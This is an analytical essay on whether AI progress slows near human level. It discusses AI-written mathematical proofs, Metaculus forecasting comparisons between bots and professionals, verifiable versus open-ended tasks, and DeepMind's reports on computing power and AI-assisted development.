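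On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem dates from the late 1970s and compares two formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a ten-by-ten table, each formula has more than 3.6 million terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes roughly n³ steps for a table with n rows. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called this, "for now", the year's most important result in computational complexity.

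These results are hard to reconcile with a severe slowdown near human level in mathematics. Companies do publish their successes, and AI may have solved the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence against this concern, because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

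The results also arrived much earlier than forecasters expected. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the website Metaculus was still that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved around 2035, and in July it had been the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, and a surprise shows only that progress was faster than people expected, not whether AI improved faster or more slowly after it passed people than before.

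The proof is also relevant to Byrnes's claim that language models don't produce useful new conceptual frameworks. Tao had said in March that a solution would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Replacing Stepanov's repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts looks like a new connection. Whether it is also a new framework will be clearer once mathematicians can explain the argument.

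### Forecasting

Metaculus also compares people with AI directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) covers questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

Bots closed a gap of about 20 points with the professionals in a year, then barely moved relative to them over the next few months. At the earlier pace, the bots would have been about five points ahead by the summer. Of the evidence here, this looks most like a slowdown on reaching human level. But it rests on only one pair of rounds, and the questions differ from round to round.

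Forecasting scores may also flatten near human level because the future is uncertain for everyone. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a forecaster's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Moving a forecast from 50% to 65% raises the score by 7.7 points on average, while moving it from 65% to the correct 70% adds only about 0.6. If professionals are already close to the best possible forecast, a much better forecaster could beat them only narrowly.

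Individual bots have done better in open competition. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest also open to people that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). This is consistent with the tie between the teams, because it is easier for a bot to beat each person in a contest than to beat the combined forecast of ten professionals, whose errors partly cancel out.

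### Checkable and open-ended work

A forecast can be scored once the event happens, and a computer can check a proof in Lean, but a business plan has no such test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI may surpass people quickly where a checker can replace the teacher, and more slowly where only people can judge the work. Williams similarly imagines AI models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

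A computer could check the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but nothing comparable could check whether an explanation was clear. The prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. OpenAI had a related problem with its Navier–Stokes result. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A successful check of the code therefore gave no assurance about the written argument. OpenAI now calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

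Other evidence suggests that AI has improved at parts of research that are harder to check. Anthropic reported that Claude, while trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, found a different result, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising that a by-product is worth publishing takes some judgement about what matters. AI can also review proofs written in prose. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models.

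These examples don't measure how fast open-ended abilities are improving, which is hard to measure because the tasks have no single correct answer. If people must judge the work, they may not recognise improvement beyond their own level, so the gap could be partly an effect of measurement. Judges could instead compare each new model's answers with the previous model's and rate the models as in chess. These ratings wouldn't be capped by a fixed answer key and could rise above human level, but only while the judges could still tell which answer was better.

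Cunningham gives an early example of how much AI's lead over people depends on the comparison. In a study that asked for unusual uses for ordinary objects, human raters scored GPT-4's ideas about one standard deviation above the average person's, but its lead shrank when the researchers counted only each participant's best idea.

### Computing power, investment and human help

A company's overall progress reflects both tasks on which AI is above human level and tasks on which it is still below. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI's own contribution (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored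 above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

A steadily rising index could hide a slowdown. Suppose a company gains 10 points a year, 5 from extra computing power and 5 from better methods and data. If running out of human teachers cut the gain from methods and data to 3, the company could still gain 10 points by buying enough computing power to get 7 from it, but at a higher cost. A company that cut its spending might also slow down at human level for reasons unrelated to its teachers.

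Help from AI could hide a slowdown in the same way. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The October statement had a different emphasis, but both could be true if AI's help offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. To separate these effects, DeepMind would have to publish how much its models improve at a fixed level of computing power and research effort, with separate figures for tasks where they perform above and below human level.

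In mathematics, AI has not yet lost its human teachers in the way Forethought's argument assumes. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture. People could not demonstrate how to solve these problems, but they had written down many of the ideas the solutions needed. Progress could still slow later, when new results depend mostly on ideas that no person has developed.
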